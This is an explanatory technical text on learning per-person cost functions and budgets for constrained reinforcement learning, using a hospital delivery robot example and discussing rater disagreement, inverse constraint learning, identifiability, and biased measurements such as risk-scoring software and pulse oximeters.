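A designer can train a cost model for the patient with the walking frame on nurses' safety labels or on recordings of nurses at work, but neither measures the harm that patient suffers. A label gives a rater's judgement of harm that usually falls on someone else, and a recording shows which limits the nurse respected but not why. To learn a separate cost function c_i for each person, the designer has to work out how far such data reflect person i's own harm and, when several people appear in the same data, how much of the harm belongs to each.

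Raters can give the same label for different reasons, because a label depends on both how much harm a rater sees and how much the rater tolerates. Suppose a close pass does 0.8 units of harm to the patient, who would accept at most 0.5 and so calls it unsafe. One nurse estimates the harm at 0.4 and tolerates up to 0.5. Another nurse correctly estimates it at 0.8 but tolerates up to 1. Both nurses call the pass safe. A model trained on the majority label learns that the pass is safe, and nobody can recover the harm to the patient or the patient's limit from it.

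### How much raters disagree

Recent measurements come mainly from people judging AI output rather than robot movements. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, and uses it to simulate the usual practice, in which three to five raters judge each image with its prompt and their average decides the label. The simulation repeatedly drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that the other panels marked safe. Women flagged 9 to 14 more cases than men, including most of the cases men flagged. The labels on these images therefore depended on which five people rated them.

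Demographic groups are only a rough guide to individuals. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a rater's own moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do. Collecting that information from every rater is expensive, so the paper treats demographics as a useful substitute. It also finds that culture matters even in general safety datasets not designed to bring out cultural differences.

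Hiring experts doesn't remove the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether an AI system's responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to clinicians working from different frameworks and norms. A hospital that replaced its volunteer raters with senior nurses might get better-informed labels that still conflict.

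The right response to disagreement between raters depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the rule that each rater seems to apply and finds three causes. Some raters misunderstand the task, which clearer instructions can fix. Others interpret a vague policy differently, which calls for a better policy. The rest differ in values, with some groups consistently prioritizing different safety concerns. This last case is the only one in which averaging the labels discards something the designer needs. The paper leaves open whether such differences reflect values, estimates of risk or experience. This gap is important for a per-person cost because a patient who has fallen before may know more about the danger than the nurse, and averaging their answers would discard that knowledge.

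None of these studies compares raters with a person who was harmed. If two groups disagree about how much a pass hurt the patient, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right, because ten nurses may all wrongly believe that a patient who says nothing doesn't mind.

### One model for everybody

The simplest approach is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit one model. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) work out when such a model keeps a safety rule that all the raters share. They assume that each rater's score for a run combines a part that reflects the rater's own tastes, such as a preference for fast deliveries, with a penalty K for each unsafe step. K is the same for every rater.

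Their first theorem is that pooling preserves the shared rule if K, the penalty for an unsafe step, is large enough. Suppose a delivery has 500 steps and a rater's tastes add or subtract at most 0.01 per step. Tastes can then move the total by at most 5 in either direction, so two runs can differ by at most 10 on taste alone. If K is more than 10, a single unsafe step outweighs any difference in taste, and every rater prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, the pooled model also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

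A pooled model may be adequate for the patient's injury cost, because nobody would trade a broken hip for a faster delivery. It may be poor for the nuisance cost, because some raters would accept startling the patient in exchange for speed and others wouldn't. Lin and Brown note that when costs vary in size, the raters reliably share only the rule against very costly actions.

Where raters disagree, the one who contributes most can take over the ranking. The reason is easiest to see by counting wins. If raters compare every pair of runs equally often, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks the runs by how many comparisons they win. Suppose the largest contributor supplies a share p of the data and places run A above run B, with N other runs in between. In that person's comparisons, A beats N + 1 more runs than B does. Among everyone else, B can be ahead by at most n − 1, where n is the number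 of runs. A therefore stays ahead if

p(N + 1) > (1 − p)(n − 1), or p > (n − 1)/(N + n).

Lin and Brown's second theorem uses the smallest N among all the pairs that raters disagree about to calculate the share of comparisons above which the pooled ranking matches the largest contributor's. With ten runs, that share is 90 per cent if some disputed runs are neighbours in the contributor's ranking, and 50 per cent if the only dispute is between the best run and the worst. If nurses with one shared opinion supply ten times as many comparisons as patients, their share is 91 per cent, so the patients' comparisons have no effect on the order of the ten runs. A smaller share can still decide many of the disputes, because the theorem gives only the share above which the largest contributor is certain to decide all of them.

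In simulations where one preference supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward scored safe runs above unsafe ones but overrated runs that suited the majority.

Lin and Brown address this by combining behaviours instead of rewards. Their system sorts the comparisons by the taste they seem to express and learns a "skill", or low-level policy, for each taste. For a new task, a second policy chooses among the skills to maximise reward. If every skill avoids unsafe steps, any sequence of skills does too. The table shows averages over six simulated tasks. A reward of 1 equals that of an agent that knows the true safety cost, and a cost of 1 equals that of an agent that ignores safety.

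| Training data and method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and pooled model, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Task reward and a model of safety comparisons alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The last row suggests a simpler remedy for researchers who can still choose what to ask raters. If raters compare runs for safety alone, as they do in Safe RLHF, their preference for speed doesn't affect their answers. This wouldn't resolve disagreement about the harm itself. The tests didn't cover such disagreement, because a script generated all the comparisons from a single safety rule. Lin and Brown acknowledge that real raters may not share such a rule, and that inconsistent safety standards become more likely as more people take part.

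### When people share a cost but not a limit

Raters may agree on how much harm a run does and still disagree about how much is acceptable. Lin and Brown discuss this case in an appendix, where every rater z uses the same cost function but has a separate limit ζ_z. All of them reject a run whose cost is above the highest of these limits, so the rule they have in common is

total cost ≤ max_z ζ_z.

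This rule describes a consensus accurately but makes a bad safety limit. Suppose the raters are the nurse, the patient and the visitor, and all three agree that the short route costs the patient 0.8. The nurse and the visitor would accept a cost to the patient of up to 2, but the patient would accept only up to 0.5. The consensus rule then permits anything up to 2, so the robot takes the short route every time, even though the patient, who bears the cost, objects.

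Switching to the lowest limit would protect the patient here, but it would also let an anxious visitor with a limit of zero keep the robot in the pharmacy. The designer needs to know whose harm each limit concerns. In a CMDP with per-person budgets, the patient's own limit of 0.5 applies to the patient's cost, regardless of how much harm to the patient the nurse would tolerate. In this model, z indexes raters, so a designer can't simply relabel ζ_z as the budget d_i.

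Combining safe skills is also no longer guaranteed to be safe when the limit applies to total cost. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a limit of 1. One skill has a cost of 1 at the first step, and the other has a cost of 1 at the second. Each skill stays within the limit alone, but an agent that switches between them can accumulate a cost of 2. Requiring the agent to use one skill for the whole run restores the guarantee but makes the agent less able to adapt to a new task.

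### A model for each group

Separate models keep a small group's judgements from disappearing into the average. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a language model that serves a main group of users and must also keep a protected group's welfare above a minimum. People in both groups compare the same pairs of responses, and the method fits a Bradley–Terry score to each group's answers, r_1 for the main users and r_2 for the protected group. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

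E[r_1] − η × (distance of π from a reference policy π_0), subject to E[r_2] ≥ J_min.

The distance is a KL divergence, η sets how strongly the method penalises it, and J_min is the minimum welfare. If the protected group's cost is −r_2 and its budget is −J_min, the problem is a one-step CMDP.

The guarantee allows for errors in the fitted scores. If the protected group's score is off by at most ε for any response, the method can raise its target from J_min to J_min + ε. The group's true average welfare is then at least J_min with high probability, provided that some policy can reach the higher target. Raising the target sacrifices some of the main users' reward. The proof assumes that each group's true score is a weighted sum of known features, so it doesn't cover harm that those features leave out.

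Latham and Moharrami say the constraint can be read as protection for a group only if the comparisons come from an identified group and someone justifies the threshold. Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of r_2, so J_min is meaningless until the designer fixes one. To avoid this problem, they suggest requiring the group to be better off by a set amount than under the reference policy. In a hospital, the reference could be the robot's current behaviour, although this would be a poor baseline if the robot already treats patients badly.

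In this model, the index identifies the people who judge and, if they judge their own welfare, the people who may be harmed. That makes the model the closest of these methods to a per-person cost. But the guarantee applies to an average over prompts and does not limit how much welfare varies within the group, so one member can still do badly.

The experiment used about 74,000 comparisons that record which response is safer and which is more helpful, and it didn't involve real groups. Safety was the main objective and helpfulness was the constraint. The method reduced the average shortfall from 0.24 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on about 7,000 test examples. The fitted models supplied these scores, so the test confirms that the algorithm can satisfy a learned constraint but doesn't establish whether it protects anyone.

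### The price in data for small groups

Latham and Moharrami assume that the protected group judges every pair. In practice, a small group usually supplies fewer judgements, so its model is less accurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examine this problem in MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that fits a separate model for each group and then maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The bound on each group's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If patients supply 1,000 comparisons and staff supply 99,000, the bound for patients is about ten times as large as the bound for staff, and patients would need 99 times as many comparisons to close the gap.

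Mukherjee and colleagues measured the effect on a language model that writes film reviews, using simulated groups that wanted different things from a review. The minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. On a ward with 30 staff, one patient who stays for three days would supply a far smaller share.

One alternative is to learn from everyone which features matter, and from each group only how much weight to give each feature. In a hospital, for example, everyone's comparisons might show that speed, distance and noise affect people. The patient's own comparisons would then be needed to learn only three weights instead of a whole neural network.

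The table gives the minority's average score in two tests. A policy with access to the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics, where the simulated groups disagreed about how a model should explain its answers.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
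| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features clearly helped the smallest groups. On mathematics, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15 per cent or more, perhaps because there was then enough data to learn preferences that the shared features didn't capture.

Mukherjee and colleagues give a bound in which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whatever the group's own size. This can't hold for a group that has supplied no comparisons, since nothing in the data would determine its weights. Shared features reduce the number of judgements a patient has to give, but the patient still has to give some. Shared features can also miss a harm that affects only that patient, such as a motor whine that interferes with a hearing aid.

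### Demonstrators who follow different rules

The same question arises with demonstrations, because one set of recordings may include several kinds of people. Methods for separating them often index each person or type, and this index can look like the i in c_i. In all three methods below, the index refers to someone who acts.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, start with unlabelled recordings of demonstrators who obey different constraints. Their method repeats three steps:

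1. For each type of demonstrator, a neural network estimates how often that type visits each state and takes each action there. The method assigns every recorded run to the type that makes it most probable.
2. The method infers a separate constraint for each type from its runs, using the usual ICRL comparison with a learner.
3. It trains a policy for each type under that type's constraint, with a bonus for behaving differently from the other types. Runs from these policies then improve the networks in the first step.

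The new method sorts whole runs because different types often behave alike for a few steps. In one test, a simulated robot of one type had to keep out of one end of a track, and a robot of the other type had to keep out of the opposite end. A method that inferred one constraint for both led to violations in 100 per cent of runs for one type and 50 per cent for the other, while the new method led to none. On two other robots, the new method violated the constraints in 25 to 55 per cent of runs. It also recovered when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20 per cent of the runs in the first round.

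Qiao and colleagues also tested recordings of motorway traffic, with one type of driver who kept at least 20 metres from other cars and another who kept at least 40. The policies learned for the first type always stayed above 20 metres, and those for the second mostly stayed above 40. Both constraints describe the driver keeping the distance. A lorry driver may leave 40 metres because the lorry brakes slowly, so the gap is little evidence of whether the vehicle in front carries a frail passenger. Giving the hospital robot a careful porter's constraint would likewise make it more careful around everyone, but wouldn't identify who needs the extra care.

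*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) makes the reverse assumption, that demonstrators all obey the same hard constraints but want different things. The method estimates the probability that each route came from each type of demonstrator, updates each type's preferences, and forbids cells that nobody visited if doing so makes the recorded routes sufficiently more probable. It then repeats these steps with the new estimates.

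They tested it on a 6-by-6 grid with water that nobody was allowed to enter. Ten of the 20 recorded routes came from a type of traveller that liked grass, and ten from a type that liked rocks. The method marked the water as forbidden, but also some permitted cells that neither type had visited. ICRL makes the same kind of error when it infers constraints from one demonstrator's habits. Over 50 repetitions, an average of 87 per cent of the cells the method marked as forbidden were truly forbidden, and it found 96 per cent of the forbidden cells.

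Recognising two types of traveller made little difference to the constraints. With only one type allowed, the figures were 86 and 94 per cent, well within the variation between repetitions. The designer also has to choose the number of types in advance. The index k identifies a type of traveller, and the shared constraint is a set of cells with no record of whom it protects. If a patient is resting in one forbidden cell and a visitor in another, the method treats both cells as it treats water.

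Sometimes the demonstrators act together, as when a nurse and a porter move a bed. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, estimate the rewards and constraints of several experts who interact. In their survey of ICRL, Liu and colleagues write the constraint in this model as a limit on one total,

E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_k c_k(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ε,

where c_k is agent k's part of the cost and ε is a single shared budget. For the bed, c_nurse and c_porter would be the shares of the danger that each of them creates. A patient whom they squeeze against the wall doesn't have an index at all.

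A designer could keep the sum and index its terms by the person harmed. The total would then be the patient's harm plus the nurse's plus the visitor's, as a per-person cost requires, but the demonstrations would still provide evidence only about the total.

### Behaviour reveals only a weighted sum

Suppose a demonstrator cares about the reward R of a path and about the total cost C_i that the path imposes on each person i, with a weight λ_i on each cost. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a path is proportional to

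e^(β(R − Σ_i λ_i C_i)).

The individual costs enter this formula only through the sum S = Σ_i λ_i C_i, so any two sets of costs and weights with the same S for every path give every path the same probability. If the designer knows R, they can learn at most S from the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help them divide S into each person's share.

Suppose, for example, that an engineer sees the hospital robot mix the two routes and knows that the short one has a reward of 10 and the long one a reward of 7. The robot mixes routes only when they tie after penalties are subtracted, so the short route's penalties must total 3 more than the long route's. Even an engineer who knew everyone's costs could explain this difference in several ways.

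| Whose cost explains the behaviour | Weight | Penalty on short route | Penalty on long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 4.29 | 3.43 | 0.43 |
| Nurse | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Visitor | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The patient's budget is the true reason. But an engineer who chose the nurse as the explanation would build a second robot that took the short route whenever the nurse was away, at a cost of 0.8 to the patient each time. Mixtures of the three explanations fit the data equally well.

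Because the nurse's and the visitor's Lagrange multipliers are zero, their costs don't affect the robot's behaviour and can't be learned from it. Watching the robot with only the nurse present wouldn't reveal the nurse's cost either. The robot would take the short route every time, which shows only that the route stays within the nurse's limit.

The problem is worse if two people always appear together. Suppose porters are the demonstrators, and on this ward a nurse always walks beside the patient. Passing at a distance of d metres adds a penalty of w_N/d for the nurse and w_P/d for the patient, where each w combines the harm to that person with the weight the porter gives it. Keeping further away lengthens the porter's path and reduces the reward by d. Since both people are at the same distance, the porter's total loss is

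(w_N + w_P)/d + d.

The most likely distance is d = √(w_N + w_P), where the loss is smallest. If porters usually leave 1 metre in the recordings, the two weights add up to 1, but the recordings contain no information about how that total is divided between them.

| Nurse's weight | Patient's weight | Distance from the pair | Distance from the patient alone | Distance from the nurse alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
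| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 m | 0.32 m | 0.95 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 m | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 m | 0.95 m | 0.32 m |

All three rows fit the recordings perfectly and would score the same on any further recordings from the ward. They differ only when the patient walks alone, with nobody there to catch a fall. A robot that had learned the first row would then pass the patient at 32 centimetres.

Hard constraints have a similar ambiguity. If no porter ever comes within a metre of the pair, the rule could protect the nurse, the patient or both. If the designer doesn't know the porters' reward, part of the penalty could belong in that reward instead, because porters may dislike walking close to people. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* assumes a known reward and learns only one constraint. It explains that with an unknown reward and several constraints, many combinations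 of reward and constraints would generate the same behaviour, so the designer would have to specify which combinations to prefer.

### Telling the people apart

The most direct solution is to record different groups of people. In the example, one set of recordings with the patient alone would be enough to determine both weights. If porters then leave 0.95 metres, w_P is 0.95², or about 0.9, and the nurse's weight is about 0.1.

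Single-person scenes aren't necessary if the groups differ enough. Suppose the recordings show a total weight of 1 for the nurse and patient, 0.5 for the nurse and visitor, and 0.7 for the patient and visitor. These are three equations in three unknowns, and the only solution is 0.4 for the nurse, 0.6 for the patient and 0.1 for the visitor. In general, the designer needs at least as many independent combinations as there are people. A recording of a new task, such as a porter fetching linen, helps separate the weights only if it also changes who is present or how close each person is.

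Even a large dataset can contain few useful recordings. If the patient is alone in 1 per cent of 10,000 passes, only 100 passes help determine how to divide the weights. The method also assumes that harms add up and that each person's harm doesn't depend on who else is present. A patient holding a nurse's arm may be steadier and less frightened than when alone, in which case the patient's harm in scenes with one person differs from that in scenes with two.

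Asking the affected people provides evidence that behaviour can't. If the patient and the nurse each label the passes for harm to themselves, the designer can fit two cost models without having to divide a combined total between them. A relative or nurse can answer for patients who are unconscious, or too confused or young to answer, but the designer should record those answers as a rater's judgement.

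The designer can also divide the sum by making assumptions. The designer might use an injury formula to calculate that the same bump harms the patient nine times as much as the nurse. If porters weigh equal harms equally, the division is then 0.9 to 0.1. Liu and colleagues describe a method of this kind, in which Liu and Zhu separate rewards from constraints by assuming that both are weighted sums of known features. This assumption lets them prove that the constraint is unique. The designer can't use the recordings to correct an error in such an assumption, because every division fits them equally well.

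A designer who can't obtain any of this evidence can use the convex safe set of Lindner and colleagues, with separate features for each person, to avoid having to divide the sum. If every recording shows equal time near the nurse and near the patient, spending time near only the patient is outside the set, so the robot would have to stay away from a patient who walked alone. This is inconvenient but much better than passing at 32 centimetres based on a guess.

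### Disregard that looks like harmlessness

Even perfect separation recovers only the product of the weight λ_i and the cost c_i. A low product can mean that the person suffers little or that the demonstrator cares little about them, and the demonstrator behaves the same way in either case.

Suppose porters leave 1 metre when they pass a visitor but only 0.5 metres when they pass a cleaner, and that a close pass does both people the same harm. With the same formula as before, the inferred weights are 1 for the visitor and 0.25 for the cleaner. A designer who treats these weights as measures of harm will conclude that close passes hurt cleaners a quarter as much as they hurt visitors. If everyone gets the same numerical budget, the robot can do the cleaner four times as much real harm as the visitor.

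Rescaling the cleaner's cost doesn't fully solve the problem if the budget is also based on the porters' behavior. Suppose the designer sets each person's budget to the average cost that the porters imposed on that person. The porters kept half as far from the cleaner as from the visitor, and halving the distance doubles the harm in this formula, so the cleaner's budget allows twice as much harm as the visitor's, whatever unit the designer uses. The budget, rather than the cost function, now reflects the porters' disregard for the cleaner.

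Raters can also pass on their disregard for some people to the cost model. If nurses label close passes as safe whenever the patient is confused and can't complain, the model learns to assign too little cost to passing close to confused patients. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how raters judge AI-generated images, cites evidence that people's experience and moral intuitions shape what they count as harm. A panel of raters who have never needed a walking frame may underrate the harm of having to step aside with one. Adding more raters of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

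This error is harder to notice than leaving a person off the list, because the cleaner has an entry, a cost function and a budget, and the robot stays within that budget.

Demonstrators' behavior can also make someone's harm look too large. Porters may protect themselves by keeping well away from a patient who hits people. A method that attributes this distance to harm the patient would suffer will give that patient an unusually high cost.

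Comparing demonstrators can reveal some cases where they disregard a person's harm. If the method of Qiao and colleagues sorted the recordings into porters and nurses, and only the porters passed close to cleaners, the designer would know that at least one group's behaviour was a poor measure of the cleaners' harm. The comparison wouldn't show which group was right, and it would miss any disregard that both groups shared. For physical injury, the designer can require the same impact to have the same cost for a cleaner as for a visitor of similar build, but the designer has to ask the cleaners about fear or annoyance.

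## Measurement errors and what they do to the agent

Suppose the hospital robot's list is complete and each person has a separate cost model, but the patient's model is wrong. The solver then uses the measured cost ĉ_i, while the patient suffers the true cost c_i. The table shows what happens when the measured cost on both routes is a fixed multiple of the true cost.

| Measured cost as a multiple of the true cost | Short trips | Reward | Patient's true cost (budget 0.5) |
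|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 9.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 57% | 8.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 21% | 7.64 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0% | 7 | 0.10 |

If the patient's cost is measured at half its true value, the short route's measured cost is 0.4, so the robot takes it every time. Measuring the cost at double its true value holds the patient's true cost to half the budget and slows the deliveries. If the measured cost is more than 5 times the true one, even the long route exceeds the budget, so no policy can meet it. Like missing a patient entirely, underestimating the cost raises the reward and leaves every recorded cost within its limit.

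The same errors in the nurse's cost would usually have no effect. With the correct mix of routes, the nurse's measured cost is 0.79 against a budget of 2, so the robot would stay within the nurse's limit even if the true cost were two and a half times as high. A designer with limited time should therefore start by checking the costs of people whose budgets bind or nearly bind.

Random errors that cancel out on average are less harmful, but the maximum in the usual cost, max(0, baseline − wellbeing), can stop them from cancelling. If a patient is exactly at the baseline and the sensor reads 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half, the measured cost is 0 for the high readings and 0.1 for the low ones. It averages 0.05 even though the patient has not been harmed, and over many steps this error could use up the whole budget.

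### How small errors add up

A cost model that looks accurate at each step can be badly wrong over a whole run. If ĉ_i never differs from c_i by more than ε, then for every policy π

|Ĵ_i(π) − J_i(π)| ≤ Σ_t γ^t ε = ε/(1 − γ),

where Ĵ_i is the expected total of the measured costs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 1, which is twice the patient's budget. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for costs inferred from demonstrations.

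The total error reaches 1 only if the model errs by 0.01 in the same direction at every step. Independent errors of that typical size, equally likely to be too high or too low, would shift the total by only about 0.07. A consistent bias, such as a biased sensor or rater produces, is therefore much more dangerous than noise.

To guarantee the patient's limit without knowing the direction of the error, the designer would have to subtract the whole error bound from the budget. That would leave a budget of −0.5, which no policy can meet. Even to keep half the budget, the designer would need a model accurate to within 0.0025 at every step.

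Yue, Li and Liu trace the error in inferred costs to mistakes about how the environment responds to actions and about what the demonstrator does. Their bound on the error from mistakes about the demonstrator becomes looser as the smallest reward that demonstrators gave up to obey the constraint shrinks. If a detour around the patient delays a nurse by only a second, a small mistake about the nurse's habits can produce a large error in the inferred cost.

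### Why the agent finds the underestimates

The bound applies to any policy, but the solver tends to select policies whose costs are underestimated. Suppose the hospital has ten shortcuts, each with a true cost to the patient of 0.6, and the model's estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate has a 16 per cent chance of falling below the budget of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten falls below it is 82 per cent. The robot then takes such a shortcut because it is fast and appears to be within budget.

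Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem in policy learning, where an optimiser can systematically exploit a model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) apply the point to safety in *Conformal Policy Control*. If a designer estimates the risk of every candidate policy and picks the most aggressive one that looks safe, they are more likely to pick a policy whose risk was underestimated.

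Constrained reinforcement learning can also underestimate costs even when the cost function is exactly right. Most algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the total future cost of each action. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 0.5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The lower of the two estimates is 0.4 three times in four, so on average it is 0.45. An algorithm that updates the critic by assuming the agent will take the action with the lower estimate passes this error back to earlier states, where it adds to similar errors.

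In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' cost estimates in two standard algorithms with the average cost of 1,000 runs under the same policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low. The simulator supplied the costs without error, so the whole gap came from learning. On a ward, this gap would add to any error in the cost function, including the tendency of ordinary Bradley–Terry models to understate rare, severe harms.

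MICE corrects the critic's underestimates by storing states in which the agent incurred a cost and adding an extra cost to similar states. It raises the extra cost while the critic's estimates are too low and reduces it when they become too high. In eight simulated tasks, MICE brought the estimates close to the true values and reduced violations, while earning rewards similar to or better than those of existing methods. But it stores only states to which the cost function assigned a cost, so if the function gives zero when a patient trips while stepping aside, MICE never stores that moment.

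### Errors that differ between people

If a measurement error were the same for everyone, a designer could correct it by adjusting all the budgets. In two well-documented cases from medicine, the error depended on who was being measured. These cases come from studies of measurement that didn't test constrained agents, so they show that a plausible measure can understate some people's needs, but not how an agent would respond.

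Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while doctors considered those above the 55th.

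At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). The software predicted medical spending as a stand-in for illness and did not use race as an input. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

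The software predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients' costs were $5,147 and White patients' $4,995. A designer who checked its predictions against spending, which it was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong. The error appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' actual health.

A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill there. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In new models trained on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total spending and 26.7 per cent when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2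 per cent of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores.

A hospital could make the same mistake with its robot by using the cost of treatment to measure the harm from a fall. The same fall would then count as less harmful if the patient received less treatment.

The other case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger or another part of the body. Melanin absorbs some of the light, which can affect the reading. According to MedTech Dive, studies that compared oximeters with blood samples found that the devices may miss low oxygen in people with darker skin.

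Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham that measured the consequences. Sleep clinics often count a disturbance in breathing only if the oximeter records a large enough drop in oxygen. The researchers identified disturbances from airflow, then checked how many also met a standard criterion of a 4 per cent drop in oxygen. The proportion was 21 per cent lower for Black than for White participants in one group of patients and 20 per cent lower in another. A score based on heart rate showed no comparable gap. In Black participants, that score was also associated with later heart problems or death, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. These results suggest that the measuring method caused the gap, although race is only a rough guide to skin tone.

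Regulators have moved slowly. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, testing oximeters on people with different skin tones. Sleep Review reported on an analysis led by Johns Hopkins researchers, which found that only 25 per cent of the summaries of devices cleared since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft of stronger recommendations, but it excludes general wellness oximeters, including many sold in pharmacies. When the FDA announced the draft, it said it expected some existing devices to meet the new criteria without major changes. Nevertheless, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency ranked the final version among its second-tier priorities for the coming year.

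Suppose the robot in a CMDP measured a patient's exertion with an oximeter that had such an error and detected 20 per cent less of the harm, as in the second row of the first table. The patient's true cost would be 0.63, a quarter over the budget. A patient with lighter skin on the same ward would have the same recorded cost but get the full protection of the limit.

### Asking people about their own harm

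A sensor can't measure fear or annoyance, so the designer has to ask those affected about these harms. People's reports have three weaknesses that matter for a binding limit.

A patient the robot wakes every night may report less distress after a month, either because the noise bothers them less or because they have stopped expecting quiet. The reported distress is the same in both cases, and the robot responds by making more noise. Suppose the patient's reported costs start out correct and then fall by 10 per cent a month while the real harm stays the same. By the fifth month the short route appears to fit within the budget, and the robot takes it every time.

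The designer can ask the patient to rate a recording of an early delivery again. If the rating has fallen, the patient's standards have changed, because the recording is the same. This doesn't show which rating is right. Measures such as hours of sleep can help settle that, as can ratings from patients who have just arrived. A designer who always trusts the earlier rating will overprotect people who have truly stopped minding.

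People also use scales differently. If two patients suffer equally from the same bump but one scores it 3 out of 10 and the other 7, equal numerical budgets let the robot do more than twice as much harm to the first. Survey researchers correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same described situations, then using those ratings to adjust each person's other answers. That works only if each situation is equally bad for everyone, which is doubtful when one patient has brittle bones.

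A simpler approach is to let each person state the most harm they would accept, measured on their own scale. Differences in scale then cancel, as with any change of unit. The disadvantage is that the person now controls both the cost and the limit.

People can gain from exaggerating the costs they report. If the patient in the corridor doubles every reported cost, the true cost they bear falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and if they multiply the reports by five, it falls to 0.1. The hospital loses up to 1.71 in reward per delivery. The nurse would gain nothing from a small exaggeration, because the nurse's budget doesn't bind. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore greatest for the people whose reports most affect the agent's behavior.

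One person's exaggeration can also make the problem unsolvable. The patient waiting for medicine, whose budget is 0.5, needs the robot to take the short route on at least 25 per cent of trips. When the patient in the corridor doubles their reports, the limit on short trips drops to 21 per cent, so no policy satisfies both constraints.

Every remedy gives something up:

- **Pooling.** The designer can use the median report of similar patients, which one person can barely move. But an unusually frail patient then gets a typical patient's cost, and the median still rises if most patients exaggerate.
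- **Checking.** The designer can compare reports with injuries, sleep or heart rate. This requires monitoring patients more closely, and it casts doubt on anyone whose suffering leaves no physical trace.
- **Rationing.** Each person can have a fixed number of points to divide between noise, close passes and delays. Exaggerating one harm then means understating another, but someone with many serious complaints gets no more points than someone with none.
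- **Charging.** People could pay for the delays that their limits cause. Protection would then depend on wealth, which would be hard to defend in a hospital.

For nuisances, accepting some exaggeration is probably better than any of these remedies. A patient who exaggerates slows the hospital somewhat, but a system designed to catch exaggeration will also discount honest patients' reports. Serious physical injury is different, because the hospital can measure it without relying on reports.

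### Margins and pessimistic estimates

The simplest safeguard is to give the solver a smaller budget, which leaves a margin for error. If the designer thinks the model could miss up to 20 per cent of the patient's harm, a budget of 0.4 instead of 0.5 is enough, since a measured cost of 0.4 then means a true cost of at most 0.5. With the smaller budget, the share of short trips falls to 43 per cent and the reward to 8.29. But this margin does not help if the model misses half the harm, because the short route then has a measured cost of 0.4, just within the reduced budget, and the robot takes it on every trip.

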